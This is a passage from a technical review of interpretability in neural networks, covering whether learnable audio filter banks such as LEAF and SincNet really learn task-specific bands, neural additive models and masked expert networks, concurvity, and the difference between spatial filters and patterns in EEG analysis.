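Training adjusts a filter bank from a starting point the engineer picks, usually the mel scale. If the filters hardly move, their bands reflect the engineer's choice more than the task. *Learnable Frontends That Do Not Learn* (Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte, 2023) tested this by training LEAF, the network front end with bell-shaped passbands, from four different starting banks of 40 filters. Two banks followed scales from hearing research, mel and Bark, while one spaced its filters evenly and one placed them at random. The two tasks were detecting speech in noise and identifying 397 bird species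 from their calls. Most of the energy in speech lies between 300 and 3,400 hertz, whereas birdsong extends from about 800 to 8,000 hertz, so the tasks should favour different bands.

They measured each filter's movement with the Jensen-Shannon distance. It treats the starting and final frequency responses as probability distributions P and Q and compares both with their average M:

D(P, Q) = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M))

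The distance is 0 for identical responses and 1 for responses that don't overlap. For two bell curves of equal width that lie close together, it works out at the shift between them divided by their width at half height. A distance of 0.07 thus corresponds to a shift of 7 percent of the filter's width, and 0.51 to a shift of just over half the width. The table gives the average distance and the F1 score with the filters frozen and trained.

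| Starting bank | Speech: distance | Speech: F1, frozen → trained | Birds: distance | Birds: F1, frozen → trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | 0.07 | 0.841 → 0.862 | 0.43 | 0.663 → 0.674 |
| Mel | 0.13 | 0.826 → 0.858 | 0.22 | 0.660 → 0.668 |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.834 → 0.860 | 0.30 | 0.660 → 0.665 |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.802 → 0.807 | 0.51 | 0.653 → 0.662 |

Training improved F1 in all eight cases, so the filters' small movements were useful. But every bank kept its initial overall shape except the random bank on birdsong, which became more evenly spaced. Even spacing scored best on both tasks, yet the mel and Bark filters did not move towards it.

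Meng, Sethu and Ambikairajah (2024), in *What is Learnt by the LEArnable Front-end (LEAF)?*, found that the filters moved even less. They trained LEAF to spot keywords, recognise emotions in speech and identify languages, starting from a mel bank each time. The filters' centre frequencies and widths did not change appreciably in any of the three tasks. Only the layer that compresses the loudness in each band changed. Freezing all of LEAF at its starting values made little difference. Keyword accuracy was 94.8 percent frozen and 95.2 percent trained, and language accuracy was 91.7 percent frozen and 91.0 percent trained.

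Meng and colleagues suggest that the starting filters may already be optimal. Zeghidour and colleagues explained similarly why LEAF's filters stayed close to the mel scale on a broad collection of sounds. They noted differences at both ends of the range, such as the lowest filter settling near 60 hertz, compared with 100 in the mel bank.

This explanation doesn't work in general, because the random bank also stayed largely in place on the speech task and scored well below the others. A weaker version is more plausible. The three orderly banks finished within 0.01 of one another on both tasks, so perhaps many banks are about equally good and training has little to gain by moving from one to another. If so, a filter's final position is very weak evidence of what the task requires.

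Anderson and colleagues blame the optimisation instead. Making the filters learn faster does not easily fix the problem, though. *EfficientLEAF* (2022) reports that a higher learning rate for the front end let some of its parameters converge but made classification worse.

Training moves the filters in some networks. Coppieters de Gibson and Garner (2022), in *Low-Level Physiological Implications of End-to-End Learning of Speech Recognition*, trained SincNet from four scales based on human hearing, one of which was the mel scale. Some filters became much wider. When training started from any of the other three scales, the filters that stayed narrow ended up closer to the mel scale than to the scale they started from. With 30 filters, training the bands reduced the share of misrecognised speech sounds from 18.0 to 17.5 percent. This is the best evidence here that training can find the same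 bands from different starting points. However, all four scales concentrate their filters in the low frequencies, so the starting points were not very different, and the comparison left out the filters that had widened.

In *Adaptive Representations of Sound for Automatic Insect Recognition* (2023), some of LEAF's 64 filters moved by several kilohertz during training, and the highest dropped from about 22 to 13 kilohertz. When sorted by frequency, the filters still largely followed their starting curve, because some had swapped places. Four filters ended up close to zero hertz, below any insect sound in the recordings, so the task probably did not need those bands.

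The problem persists in newer designs. *FiTS* (2026) gives each artificial neuron a trainable target frequency and compares several sets of starting frequencies. Training the frequencies raised accuracy from 92.3 to 93.0 percent when they started with logarithmic spacing, but lowered it from 91.7 to 91.0 percent when they started with linear spacing. These changes are about the size of the variation between runs, but training clearly did not close the accuracy gap between the two starting sets.

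Zhang, Wickramasinghe and colleagues (2025), in *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?*, cite the lack of movement in LEAF's filters. They fix the centre frequencies and instead let a small controller network adjust each filter's width from moment to moment, so a filter has no single learned band to interpret. The width is the centre frequency divided by the Q-factor, so a filter at 3,000 hertz is 2,000 hertz wide when Q is 1.5 and 1,200 hertz wide when Q is 2.5.

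The ship-recognition network has no preset filter bank. Its filters have free weights that start as random noise, so any band they acquire must come from training. The most sharply tuned filter at each of three lengths ended up at about 354, 121 and 30 hertz, with the longer filters at the lower frequencies. But these are not necessarily the bands that best distinguish the ships, because the gradient of a free filter is larger at frequencies where the recordings are strong, and training may therefore favour loud bands. The three filters are also weak evidence about the rest, since they were picked for being the most sharply tuned.

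### Untrained networks that score as well

A good score suggests that training found useful features only if the same network scores worse without training. Jeon and colleagues checked this for their own network and five public ones, all pretrained on large collections of EEG recordings. For each network, they built a version with the same architecture but random weights, froze both, and trained the same kind of probe on the internal values of each.

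On the imagined-movement task, their own network scored 0.708 at its best layer, and an untrained copy scored 0.702. The copy had the same misplaced filters and passed on the same slow signals, so the score came from the architecture and the probe. The movement task also could not have determined the trained network's frequency bands, because only the probe used the task's labels.

Among the other comparisons, the untrained twin did at least as well as the trained network for three of six networks on sleep stages, three of six on emotions, and two of five on a second imagined-movement task. It did so for only one of six on detecting P300, a brain response to a rare, unexpected event. Training could make a real difference, as with the public network CBraMod, which scored 0.596 on sleep stages while its untrained twin scored 0.461. Small gaps are weak evidence, because two random twins of the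 same network differed by 0.030 on average.

An untrained network can do this well because random weights scramble a signal without necessarily destroying the information in it, and the probe only has to find a combination of values that recovers it. The same caution applies when an engineer freezes only the filter bank and trains everything after it, as Meng and colleagues did with LEAF. If the score stays about as high, the later layers can work with the starting bands. A network with a trained filter bank may still use the bands it learned, but its score doesn't show that it needed to learn them.

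### Frequencies that later layers create

The bands of the first layer describe frequencies in the recording. Later layers can contain frequencies that the recording did not. Squaring a 10 hertz wave, for example, gives

cos²(2π · 10t) = ½ + ½ cos(2π · 20t)

which is a constant plus a 20 hertz wave. Nothing at 10 hertz remains. With two waves in the band, at angles a and b, there are more products:

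(cos a + cos b)² = 1 + ½ cos 2a + ½ cos 2b + cos(a − b) + cos(a + b)

Squaring the sum of a 10 hertz wave and a 12 hertz wave produces waves at 2, 20, 22 and 24 hertz. The 2 hertz wave matches the rate at which the two original waves move in and out of step. An engineer who found this 2 hertz wave in a later layer might label the feature "slow brain activity", although the recording contained nothing at 2 hertz and the feature depends entirely on the band around 11 hertz.

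LEAF squares its filtered signals too, but each of its filters produces two waves a quarter of a cycle apart. The squares of such a pair add up to a constant, cos² + sin² = 1, so the waves at double the frequency cancel, but the 2 hertz wave remains.

Other common operations have similar effects. Replacing negative values with zero turns a 10 hertz wave into a constant, a weaker 10 hertz wave and additional waves at 20, 40 and higher multiples. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each short group of samples, can lower a frequency. At 16,000 samples a second, a 4,000 hertz wave can take the values

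1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0

and the largest values in successive groups of three are 1, 1, 1, 0. This pattern repeats every 12 original samples, or 1,333 times a second.

These distortions may also influence which bands training selects. Coppieters de Gibson and Garner wondered why SincNet learns wide filters, since a later layer could produce the same signal by adding the outputs of several narrow ones. They suspected that max-pooling right after the filters spoils the sum by discarding the waves' relative timing. When they moved the pooling to a later layer, the error rate of a network with 30 filters fell from 17.5 to 16.8 percent. Some wide filters still appeared, so pooling is only a partial explanation. Still, a filter's width may partly reflect the pooling that follows it and not just the properties of speech.

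Later layers can also affect the order of the filters. *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR* (2025) found that frequencies rose or fell steadily across neighbouring filters in one speech recogniser, but not in two others. The order probably arises because the next layer in that recogniser combines only small groups of neighbouring filters.

### Checks that would support the conclusion

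The easiest check is to measure which frequencies the filters pass. An engineer can feed sine waves through the finished layer, or compute the frequency response from the weights that the network applies. The speech-recognition comparison used the second method and sorted its filters by their peak frequency and the points on either side where the power falls to half. Either method would have exposed the EEG error in minutes, which reading the stored cut-offs would not have done.

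To test whether training produced a frequency band, an engineer has to train the network from several different initial filter banks, including some with no narrow filter in that band. Using new random seeds is not enough if every run starts from the same mel scale. If the band keeps appearing from unrelated starts, that is good evidence that something in the data or the architecture favours it. The engineer can then check whether learning the band improved the results by comparing the network with two controls, one trained with its filters frozen at their starting values and one not trained at all.

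To test whether the results depend on the band, the engineer could filter 2 to 4 kilohertz out of the motor's vibration records and run the trained network on them. If the network starts missing faults, it was probably using the band, although some of the misses may occur because the filtered signals are unlike any it was trained on. Retraining the network on the filtered records would instead test whether the task can be done without the band.

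The scaling error in the EEG network accidentally created a version of the retraining test. With almost no power left between 8 and 30 hertz, the network still scored about 0.71 on imagined movement with its weights frozen, while the best of the five public networks scored 0.57. A score of 0.71 evidently doesn't require those rhythms. Higher scores may require them, since the classifier that reads power in five bands reached at least 0.73, and CBraMod reached 0.85 once Jeon and colleagues trained all its weights on the task. On recordings of people with and without Alzheimer's disease, which alters the brain's rhythms, the network with the misplaced filters scored only 0.64, against at least 0.95 for the band-power classifier. These comparisons are suggestive at best because the networks also differ in other ways.

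Removing one band at a time can also miss a band that matters. If a damaged bearing makes the motor's housing ring at both 3 and 7 kilohertz, the network may detect the fault from either frequency alone. Removing either 2 to 4 kilohertz or 6 to 8 kilohertz then leaves the alarm unchanged, and it fails only when both bands are removed.

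## Separate sub-networks for separate sensors or input groups

A network can exclude a sensor completely by omitting its connections, whereas no finite filter can block a frequency band completely. The simplest design of this kind is the additive model. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) applies this design to tabular data, treating each column as one input.

### One sub-network per input

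A neural additive model computes

g(E[y]) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

where x₁ to x_K are the inputs, β is a constant, and each f is a small network that takes in one number and puts out one number. E[y] is the expected value of the target. The link function g puts it on a scale where effects can simply add up. For a quantity such as remaining life, g usually changes nothing. For a yes-or-no question, g turns the probability p into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Training adjusts all the sub-networks together.

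No connection leads from the temperature reading to the vibration sub-network f₁, so f₁ cannot change when the temperature does. The sum adds a second assurance. If the vibration reading goes from v to v′, the right-hand side changes by

f₁(v′) − f₁(v)

at every temperature. An engineer can plot f₁ against the vibration reading, and this one curve, the shape function, gives the effect of vibration on every motor. Agarwal and colleagues call these curves an exact description of how the model computes its prediction, and on the scale of the sum they are right. On the scale of probabilities, the same contribution can have different effects. A vibration reading that adds 1 to the log-odds of a fault raises a probability of 50 percent to 73 percent, but one of 90 percent only to 96.

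The height of each curve is arbitrary at first, because adding 5 to f₁ and subtracting 5 from f₂ changes no prediction. Agarwal and colleagues therefore subtract each curve's average over the training data and add it to β. A contribution of −2 years from vibration then means 2 years less than vibration's average contribution in the training data.

The type of unit inside the sub-networks also affects the curves. Ordinary units tend to produce smooth ones, so Agarwal and colleagues introduced a unit that can produce sharp jumps:

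h(x) = σ(e^w · (x − b))

The trained number w is in an exponent, so a small change in w makes the unit much steeper. On records of intensive-care patients, models with these units learned more jagged curves than models with ordinary units, but both predicted deaths about equally well. A doctor therefore could not tell from their accuracy whether a particular jump in a curve was real.

### What a sum cannot express

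An additive model can be far off when heat harms a motor only if the motor also shakes. Suppose that a motor lasts 4 years if it both runs hot and shakes, and 10 years otherwise. With equal numbers of motors for each combination of heat and shaking, the best additive model predicts 11.5 years for a cool, steady motor, 8.5 for one that only runs hot or only shakes, and 5.5 for one that does both. Every prediction is off by 1.5 years, and the model's curves wrongly show that heat and shaking each do harm on their own.

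The following combination of the four lifetimes measures what the model misses:

life(hot, shaking) − life(hot, steady) − life(cool, shaking) + life(cool, steady) = 4 − 10 − 10 + 10 = −6

For an additive model, the combination is always zero because each sub-network output appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) proves the converse. If all combinations of readings are possible, and the combination is zero for every pair of data points and every choice of the input to swap between them, the function is additive.

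Agarwal and colleagues compared their models with linear models, in which each input's curve is a straight line, and with unrestricted networks, which can combine inputs freely. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for the first two data sets (higher is better, and 1 is perfect) and the typical error for the last two (lower is better).

| Prediction | Linear model | Neural additive model | Unrestricted network |
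|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in intensive care | 0.791 | 0.830 | 0.832 |
| Credit-card fraud | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.978 |
| House prices in California | 0.728 | 0.562 | 0.492 |
| Credit scores | 4.344 | 3.490 | 3.324 |

Banning interactions barely hurt performance on the two classification tasks, but it raised the error in predicting house prices by 14 percent. A likely reason is how the model handles location. Its curve for longitude jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles, and it has to apply the same jump to every other place at the same longitude.

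Di Cecco trained an ordinary dense network on the same housing data and added a penalty, the average square of the four-term combination, which discourages interactions without forbidding them. A mild penalty removed 91 percent of the measured interaction and raised the mean squared error by only 0.008. Reducing the interaction almost to zero raised the error from 0.370 to 0.470. The network evidently needed only a small part of its interactions between inputs. On three clinical data sets, every kind of additive model he tried beat the dense network, so ruling out interactions can even help.

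A penalty doesn't guarantee which inputs a feature depends on, though, because it only acts on pairs of training points. The network can still combine its inputs in regions where it had no data.

### Masks that keep groups apart through many layers

Giving each number its own sub-network makes little sense for a vibration sensor that delivers thousands of samples a second. Afchar and Hennequin, whose masked weights appeared earlier, sort the inputs into groups, choose which combinations of groups they want to tell apart, and give each combination its own sub-network, called an expert. For the motor, the combinations could be vibration alone, temperature alone, and both together. The joint expert can learn that heat harms the motor only when it is shaking, so this design recovers the interactions that an additive model loses. It also records that the prediction needed both sensors.

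The list has to be short. Ten groups have 1,023 possible combinations, and Afchar and Hennequin choose theirs by hand.

The masks cover the deeper layers as well as the first. If h_v, h_t and h_j are the hidden units of the vibration, temperature and joint experts, the next layer computes

h_v′ = σ(W_vv h_v)

h_t′ = σ(W_tt h_t)

h_j′ = σ(W_jv h_v + W_jt h_t + W_jj h_j)

where each W is a block of trained weights. The joint expert may reuse the units of the two smaller experts, because everything they receive is on its own permitted list, but no block leads the other way. Afchar and Hennequin apply the same masks to attention layers by giving each expert its own set of attention heads.

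Groups can also mix during training. The joint expert's error could propagate back through W_jv and change the vibration expert's weights. The vibration expert's units would still depend only on vibration inputs, but they would be trained partly to improve the joint expert's predictions. Afchar and Hennequin block this gradient, so the vibration expert is trained only on its own error.

### One output as prediction and confidence

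Each expert ends in a tanh function, which keeps its output F between −1 and 1. The network uses F to calculate both the predicted fault probability, (F + 1)/2, and the confidence, |F|. An output of 0.9 gives a fault probability of 95 percent with confidence 0.9, and an output of −0.2 gives a probability of 40 percent with confidence 0.2.

An expert on a single group gets a weight α equal to its confidence. The weight of a larger expert also depends on how unsure the smaller ones inside it are:

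α_i = |F_i| · Π (1 − |F_k|)

where the product runs over all experts k whose groups are a proper part of expert i's groups. The final prediction is the weighted average of all the experts' probabilities.

Suppose the vibration expert puts out 0.9, the temperature expert −0.2 and the joint expert 0.8. The joint expert's weight is

0.8 × (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.064

The three weights add up to 1.164. Dividing by this total gives vibration a share of about 77 percent, temperature 17 percent and the joint expert 5.5 percent. The predicted fault probability is

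(0.9 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.064 × 0.90) / 1.164 ≈ 0.85

The joint expert is nearly as confident as the vibration expert, but it hardly counts, because one sensor already seems to be enough.

The experts' outputs and their weights before division keep the dependence guarantee, so the vibration expert's 0.9 cannot change with temperature. Its share can still change, because the weight is divided by the sum of all the experts' weights. Suppose a new temperature reading raises the temperature expert's confidence from 0.2 to 0.9, while the vibration reading and the joint expert's output of 0.8 stay the same. The joint weight falls to 0.008, the total rises to 1.808, and the vibration share drops from 77 to 50 percent. When an engineer compares the vibration shares of two motors, the result therefore also depends on the motors' temperatures.

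The rule also works well only when confident experts are right. If the vibration expert wrongly predicts a fault with high confidence, it suppresses the output of the only expert that could have used the temperature to correct the error. Training makes such mistakes less likely because the error measure penalizes them heavily, but they can still occur on new motors.

### Synthetic clusters and skipped songs

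Afchar and Hennequin first tested the network on a problem with a known answer. They scattered points with two coordinates around eight centres and gave each cluster one of two labels. One coordinate was enough to classify the four inner clusters, but the four outer ones needed both. A joint expert could have solved the whole problem, so the network didn't have to use the single-coordinate experts to predict the labels. The network correctly classified all but a few points at the edges, and it assigned the inner clusters to the single-coordinate experts and the outer ones to the joint expert, as intended.

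The larger test was to predict which songs listeners skip. The network receives the first half of a listening session, including the skips, and only the songs from the second half, and it predicts which of those songs the listener skipped. Afchar and Hennequin, who work at Deezer, used eight experts for the Spotify data, which contain about 150 million sessions, and ten for the Deezer data, which contain 10 million.

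| Correct predictions | Best simple rule | Ordinary network | Masked network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | 63.0% | 72.2% | 70.9% |
| Deezer | 70.1% | 78.9% | 77.7% |

The simple rules, such as repeating the last skip, use only the skips in the first half. The masks lowered performance by a little over one percentage point. On a third task, recommending films, the drop was somewhat larger. The film a user had watched was among the network's top ten in 67.8 percent of cases with masks, compared with 71.5 percent without them.

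For both streaming services, the expert that received only the listener's earlier behaviour had by far the largest weight. On Spotify, experts that used information about the songs and had no access to earlier skips could predict about a quarter of the skips. Afchar and Hennequin conclude that most skips result from patterns of interaction and do not depend on other data. The first claim is plausible, because listeners skip in runs and skip their favourite songs almost as often as others. The second is too strong. A small expert's confidence lowers the weight of every larger expert that contains it, so a large weight for earlier behaviour shows only that this behaviour was enough to predict the skip. The songs could still have caused the skips, since a listener may have skipped five in a row because all five were bad.

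### Designs that relax the separation

Some later networks combine the inputs at one stage and keep them separate at another. The stage at which the inputs mix determines whether a feature is still guaranteed to depend only on its own sensor or input group.

*FocusLearn* (Su, Kloukinas and d'Avila Garcez, 2023) combines the inputs only during training. A recurrent network, which reads a time series step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps, processes all of them together. An attention layer then scores the inputs and selects the best ten. Each selected input gets its own module, and the attention scores multiply the module's starting weights. After training, Su and colleagues remove the recurrent network and the attention layer, leaving an additive model in which each module receives one raw input, so the guarantee holds. The other inputs influenced which modules exist and their starting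 weights, but they cannot change a module's output on a new example.

FocusLearn did much better than a neural additive model on four sets of time series. In forecasting air pollution in Beijing, it had a percentage error of 0.26, compared with 0.52 for the additive model and 0.29 for a recurrent network. In predicting whether a person's eyes were open from the voltages at 14 EEG electrodes, it was right 82 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the additive model and 50 percent for the recurrent network.

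The additive model's structure can't explain these gaps. The finished FocusLearn is itself an additive model of ten inputs, and an additive model of all 14 electrodes can imitate it by keeping the other four curves flat. The 14-electrode model's training must therefore have gone badly. Another test also suggests a training problem. When Su and colleagues gave FocusLearn all 21 inputs for predicting rain instead of the best ten, its accuracy fell by more than half, to below 43 percent, far worse than forecasting a dry day every time.

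The curves for the EEG task also show that the attention layer can select electrodes that contribute little to the prediction. Of the ten it selected, one above the left ear contributed nearly everything, two contributed very little, and seven contributed almost nothing.

MultiModN, by Swamy, Satayeva and colleagues (2023), in *MultiModN*, mixes its inputs when it makes a prediction. It handles inputs of different types, such as X-rays and written notes, one after another. A list of numbers, the state, passes along the sequence, and each module updates it:

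s₁ = e₁(vibration, s₀), s₂ = e₂(temperature, s₁)

Here s₀ is a starting state and e₁ and e₂ are the modules. Other modules, called decoders, can compute a prediction from the state after any step. The second module receives the temperature and the state that the first module produced, so its output can depend on both sensors. The architecture still provides a weaker guarantee that no state can depend on an input that comes later in the sequence, and that if the network skips a module, the prediction cannot depend on that module's sensor.

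Swamy and colleagues measure a module's contribution in two ways. They run the module alone and compute how far the prediction moves from the one made from the starting state, or they run all modules in order and record the prediction after each. The two methods can disagree. Suppose a hot, shaking motor has a life of 4 years, and the network predicts 10 years from the starting state, 10 after either sensor alone, and 4 after both. Each module contributes 0 when run alone, but in sequence, whichever module runs second lowers the prediction by 6 years.

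MultiModN matched a network that joins all the inputs at once on ten tasks in medicine, education and weather forecasting. Its advantage was clearest when data were missing. Swamy and colleagues removed one type of input from the training records of up to 80 percent of the patients with one diagnosis and none of the others, so that a gap in the record indicated the diagnosis. Then they tested on patients with the opposite pattern. The comparison network, which fills gaps with neutral values, had learned to predict the diagnosis from the gaps and scored 0.385, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. MultiModN's score fell by about 10 percent, and it did as well with the reversed gaps as with complete records, so it had apparently learned little from the gaps.

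| Design | What a sub-network receives when it makes a prediction | What its share of the prediction can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Neural additive model | One input | That input |
| Masked experts | One permitted combination of groups | All groups, because of the division by the total |
| FocusLearn | One selected input | That input |
| MultiModN, run in sequence | One type of input and the state | That input and all earlier ones |

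### When two sensors carry the same information

In one task, FocusLearn used measurements of the surrounding sound to predict how long people would wear their hearing aids. The curve for sound pressure was flat, but two of the other measurements are computed partly from sound pressure. In an additive model, a flat curve can mean that an input is irrelevant or that other inputs already provide the same information.

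When two sensors always give the same reading t, as in the motor records where vibration and temperature were equal, many pairs of curves fit equally well. For a target of 2t, the pairs (2t, 0) and (5t, −3t) both predict perfectly, and so does (2t + ct, −ct) for any c. But their predictions differ when the readings differ. If a new motor gives readings of 2 and 1, the first pair predicts 4 and the second predicts 7.

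Statisticians call this condition concurvity. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define it as the existence of a constant c₀ and functions g₁ to g_K, not all zero, that the model could learn and that cancel on every training example:

c₀ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_K(x_K) = 0

Adding a multiple of these functions to the model's curves does not change any of its predictions on the training data. For the two identical sensors, the functions are g₁ = t and g₂ = −t.

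If the functions are straight lines, this is the problem of correlated inputs in linear regression. It is more common when the functions are flexible curves. Suppose one sensor reads z, which is positive as often as negative, and another reads |z|. The two readings are uncorrelated, so a linear model can separate their effects. But a sub-network can compute |z| from the first reading, which duplicates the second. When Siems and colleagues trained an additive model on such data, with |z| as the target, the outputs of its two sub-networks had a correlation of 0.92.

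Concurvity can also occur in a model with only one input. Some forecasting models describe a time series as a daily pattern plus a weekly pattern, each a sum of waves. The seventh weekly wave completes seven cycles a week, the same as the first daily wave. By default, the model that Siems and colleagues studied uses only three weekly waves, so there is no overlap. With 400 waves in each pattern, 57 weekly waves duplicate daily ones. With this larger setting, the model fitted the data better but learned rapid daily and weekly swings that cancelled each other.

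### Penalising correlated curves

Siems and colleagues' remedy is to add a penalty to the training error:

error + λR, where R = average over all pairs i, j of |Corr(f_i(x_i), f_j(x_j))|

λ sets the strength of the penalty. R is 0 if the outputs of different sub-networks are uncorrelated and 1 if they are all perfectly correlated. Pairwise uncorrelated functions cannot cancel unless they are all zero everywhere, so R = 0 rules out concurvity. For the identical sensors, the pair (5t, −3t) has R = 1 and (2t, 0) has R = 0.

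But (0, 2t) also has R = 0. In a test with two identical inputs, the penalised models relied on one or the other depending on their random starting weights. When the inputs had a correlation of 0.9 and only the first affected the target, the models relied on the first more often because it predicted the target slightly better.

On the California house price data, the penalty lowered R from about 0.2 to 0.05 and raised the average test error by about 10 percent, from 0.58 in 60 training runs without the penalty to 0.64 in 60 runs with it. Agarwal and colleagues report an error of 0.728 for a linear model, so the penalty removed about two fifths of the additive model's advantage over the linear model.

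In return, the curves became easier to read. Without the penalty, the number of households and the population size had large effects that mostly cancelled, whereas with it both effects were small. The importance of each input, measured as the average distance of its curve from the curve's mean, also varied less between runs. For latitude and longitude, however, the importance values fell into two clusters, because some runs relied more on latitude and others on longitude. Someone who trains the model only once would not see that another run can give a different answer.

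The penalty can also move a model away from the true relationship. Suppose that wear equals vibration plus temperature, and the two readings have a correlation of 0.5. With enough records, the data determine both effects. But R is 0.5 for the correct model, because the true contributions are correlated. If the curves are straight lines, only dropping a sensor brings R to zero.

### What remains undetermined

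Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, argue that even a stable and accurate additive model may give only one of several possible accounts of the data. In one example, three of seven inputs directly affect the target. One of the three, x₅, is the square of another input, x₃, plus a little noise. An additive model with the three correct inputs had a typical error of 0.528. Replacing x₅ with x₃ gave an error of 0.539, and the variation between runs was about 0.01. If the inputs were sensors, an engineer would have two models of nearly equal accuracy in which different sensors appear to affect the target.

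They also show that uncorrelated curves can remain dependent. Their target is

min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

with a correlation of 0.9 between the inputs. As the penalty grew stronger, the outputs of the two sub-networks became less correlated but stayed linked in a non-linear way. The example shows a second problem too. The smaller of two numbers is their average minus half the distance between them, so the target equals

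0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ − ½|x₁ − x₂|

An ordinary additive model will therefore learn curves that rise through the middle of the data, although the formula as first written gives each input a falling effect of its own. Both formulas are correct, because when inputs interact, the separate effect of each one depends on how one chooses to divide the total.

Zhang and colleagues suggest giving experts in the subject a set of well-fitting models instead of a single one. That seems sensible for questions about the world, but a single model's curves are enough to show what that model does.

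Concurvity becomes severe when one of the inputs is an image, because a large sub-network can extract almost any information from it. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of predicting alcohol misuse from brain scans. If misuse is more common among men in the data, a network that can recognise sex from the scan will assign a higher risk to any male-looking brain. A second sub-network that receives only the person's sex should take over this part of the prediction. But on a limited sample, the image sub-network can reproduce the effect of sex so closely that the data don't determine how to divide it between the two sub-networks, and their separate effects can remain unstable even when the predictions have stabilised.

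A common response is to make the predictions uncorrelated with the unwanted variable. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that this does not in general recover the true effect, and the motor shows why. Let wear again equal vibration plus temperature, with a correlation of 0.5 and equal variances. A model that receives only vibration learns

wear = 1.5 · vibration

because each unit of vibration comes with half a unit of temperature on average. Subtracting the part that temperature predicts leaves

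1.5 · (vibration − 0.5 · temperature)

which is uncorrelated with temperature. The effect of vibration is still 1.5, and the true value is 1.

Their own method first trains the image network, then freezes all of it except the last layer. They refit that layer together with the effect of the second variable, using data that was not used to train the frozen layers. This leaves far fewer adjustable weights that could imitate the second variable. On simulated images with known effects, training everything together eventually found the true effects, but refitting the last layer needed fewer images. The method requires a measurement of the second variable and assumes that the two effects are additive.

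Di Cecco tests whether different procedures arrive at the same curves. He compares fixed masks, a penalty on interactions followed by pruning, sums of very small decision trees, and backfitting, an older method that fits one curve at a time to whatever the others leave unexplained. He reports that the procedures that converge agree on the curves. This is reassuring but a little surprising, because Siems and colleagues found large differences between runs of a single procedure on the same housing data. The two results can be compatible. Latitude and longitude are strongly but not perfectly correlated in California, so one set of smooth curves may fit best, and a procedure that trains long enough may find it.

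When different training methods produce the same curve for a sensor, the curve is unlikely to be an accident of one method. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the data determine the curve. For example, if two sensors always give the same reading t and the target is 2t, any method that starts from flat curves and adjusts both at the same rate will learn the curve t for each sensor. Several such methods would agree perfectly, but the curves 5t and −3t would fit the data just as well.

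## From sensor weights to the sources of a signal

When each sensor has its own sub-network, an engineer can identify which sensor a feature depends on. Researchers who record brain activity usually want to know which part of the brain a feature comes from, and they cannot determine this from a single sensor. An electrode on the scalp picks up activity from many parts of the brain, along with signals from the heartbeat, eye movements and muscle tension. To isolate one source, a network has to combine electrodes, usually by taking a weighted sum of their readings, and the set of weights is called a spatial filter.

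Even when a filter works perfectly, the place where its weights are largest on a map of the head may not be where the source is. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) explain why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*.

### A large weight on a sensor without the signal

Their simplest example has the same structure as the motor with its two sensors. Sensor 1 picks up the brain signal s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and sensor 2 picks up only the disturbance:

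x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

As with the motor, the filter w = (1, −1) recovers s exactly. Both weights have the same size, although sensor 2 contains none of the signal. Haufe and colleagues point out that two nonzero weights imply only that at least one of the sensors contains the signal.

To find the source, a researcher needs the spatial pattern, which lists how strongly the signal appears at each sensor. The pattern follows from the filter and the covariance matrix of the data, Σ. Suppose s and d are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Sensor 1 then has a variance of 2 and sensor 2 a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1 because they share d. Multiplying the matrix by the filter gives

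Σw = (2 · 1 + 1 · (−1), 1 · 1 + 1 · (−1)) = (1, 0)

so the signal appears only at sensor 1. This works because each entry of Σw is the covariance between one sensor and the filter's output. The output is s, and sensor 2 has nothing in common with s. A stronger heartbeat doesn't change the result. If d has a variance of 4, the product is (5 − 4, 4 − 4), which is again (1, 0).

A sensor without the signal can even get the larger weight. In a second example, a classifier distinguishes two conditions, such as imagining a movement of the left or the right hand. Only the average reading of sensor 1 differs between the conditions. But the noise at sensor 1 tends to be about −2 times the noise at sensor 2, so adding twice the second reading cancels much of it. The best linear classifier therefore has the weights (1, 2). Its output correlates at 0.92 with the true condition, compared with 0.83 for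 sensor 1 alone. The pattern is again proportional to (1, 0).

A sensor can also have zero weight even though it contains the signal. If sensor 1 reads s without noise and sensor 2 reads s + d, the best filter is (1, 0), because the second reading would only add noise. The pattern is (1, 1), since both sensors contain the signal. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses such weights to decide where to cut, and who could therefore remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

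Weights on different moments in time can mislead in the same way. A classifier that detects the brain's response to a stimulus may subtract the activity before the stimulus from the activity after it. The earlier period then gets a large weight, which a reader could mistake for evidence that the brain responded before the stimulus.

A filter and its pattern have the same shape if the noise is equally strong at every sensor and uncorrelated between sensors. Brain recordings rarely meet this condition, because a heartbeat or an eye movement reaches many sensors at once.

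For several filters, written as the columns of a matrix W, Haufe and colleagues give the patterns as

A = Σ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

where Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of the filters' outputs. The last factor separates outputs that rise and fall together.

A pattern can be well determined even when the weights are not. If two sensors always give the same reading t, with a variance of 1, the filters (2, 0) and (5, −3) both output 2t. This is the simplest form of concurvity. The weights differ, but the pattern Σw, where Σ is the sensors' covariance matrix, is (2, 2) for both filters.

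A pattern is evidence about what a feature represents, but the filter is still needed to show which sensors the feature depends on, including any that only cancel a disturbance.

### Spatial and temporal filters in one branch

Many compact networks for brain signals begin with a set of parallel branches. Each branch computes a weighted sum of the sensors and then passes the result through a temporal filter h:

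r(t) = (wᵀx(t)) ∗ h(t)

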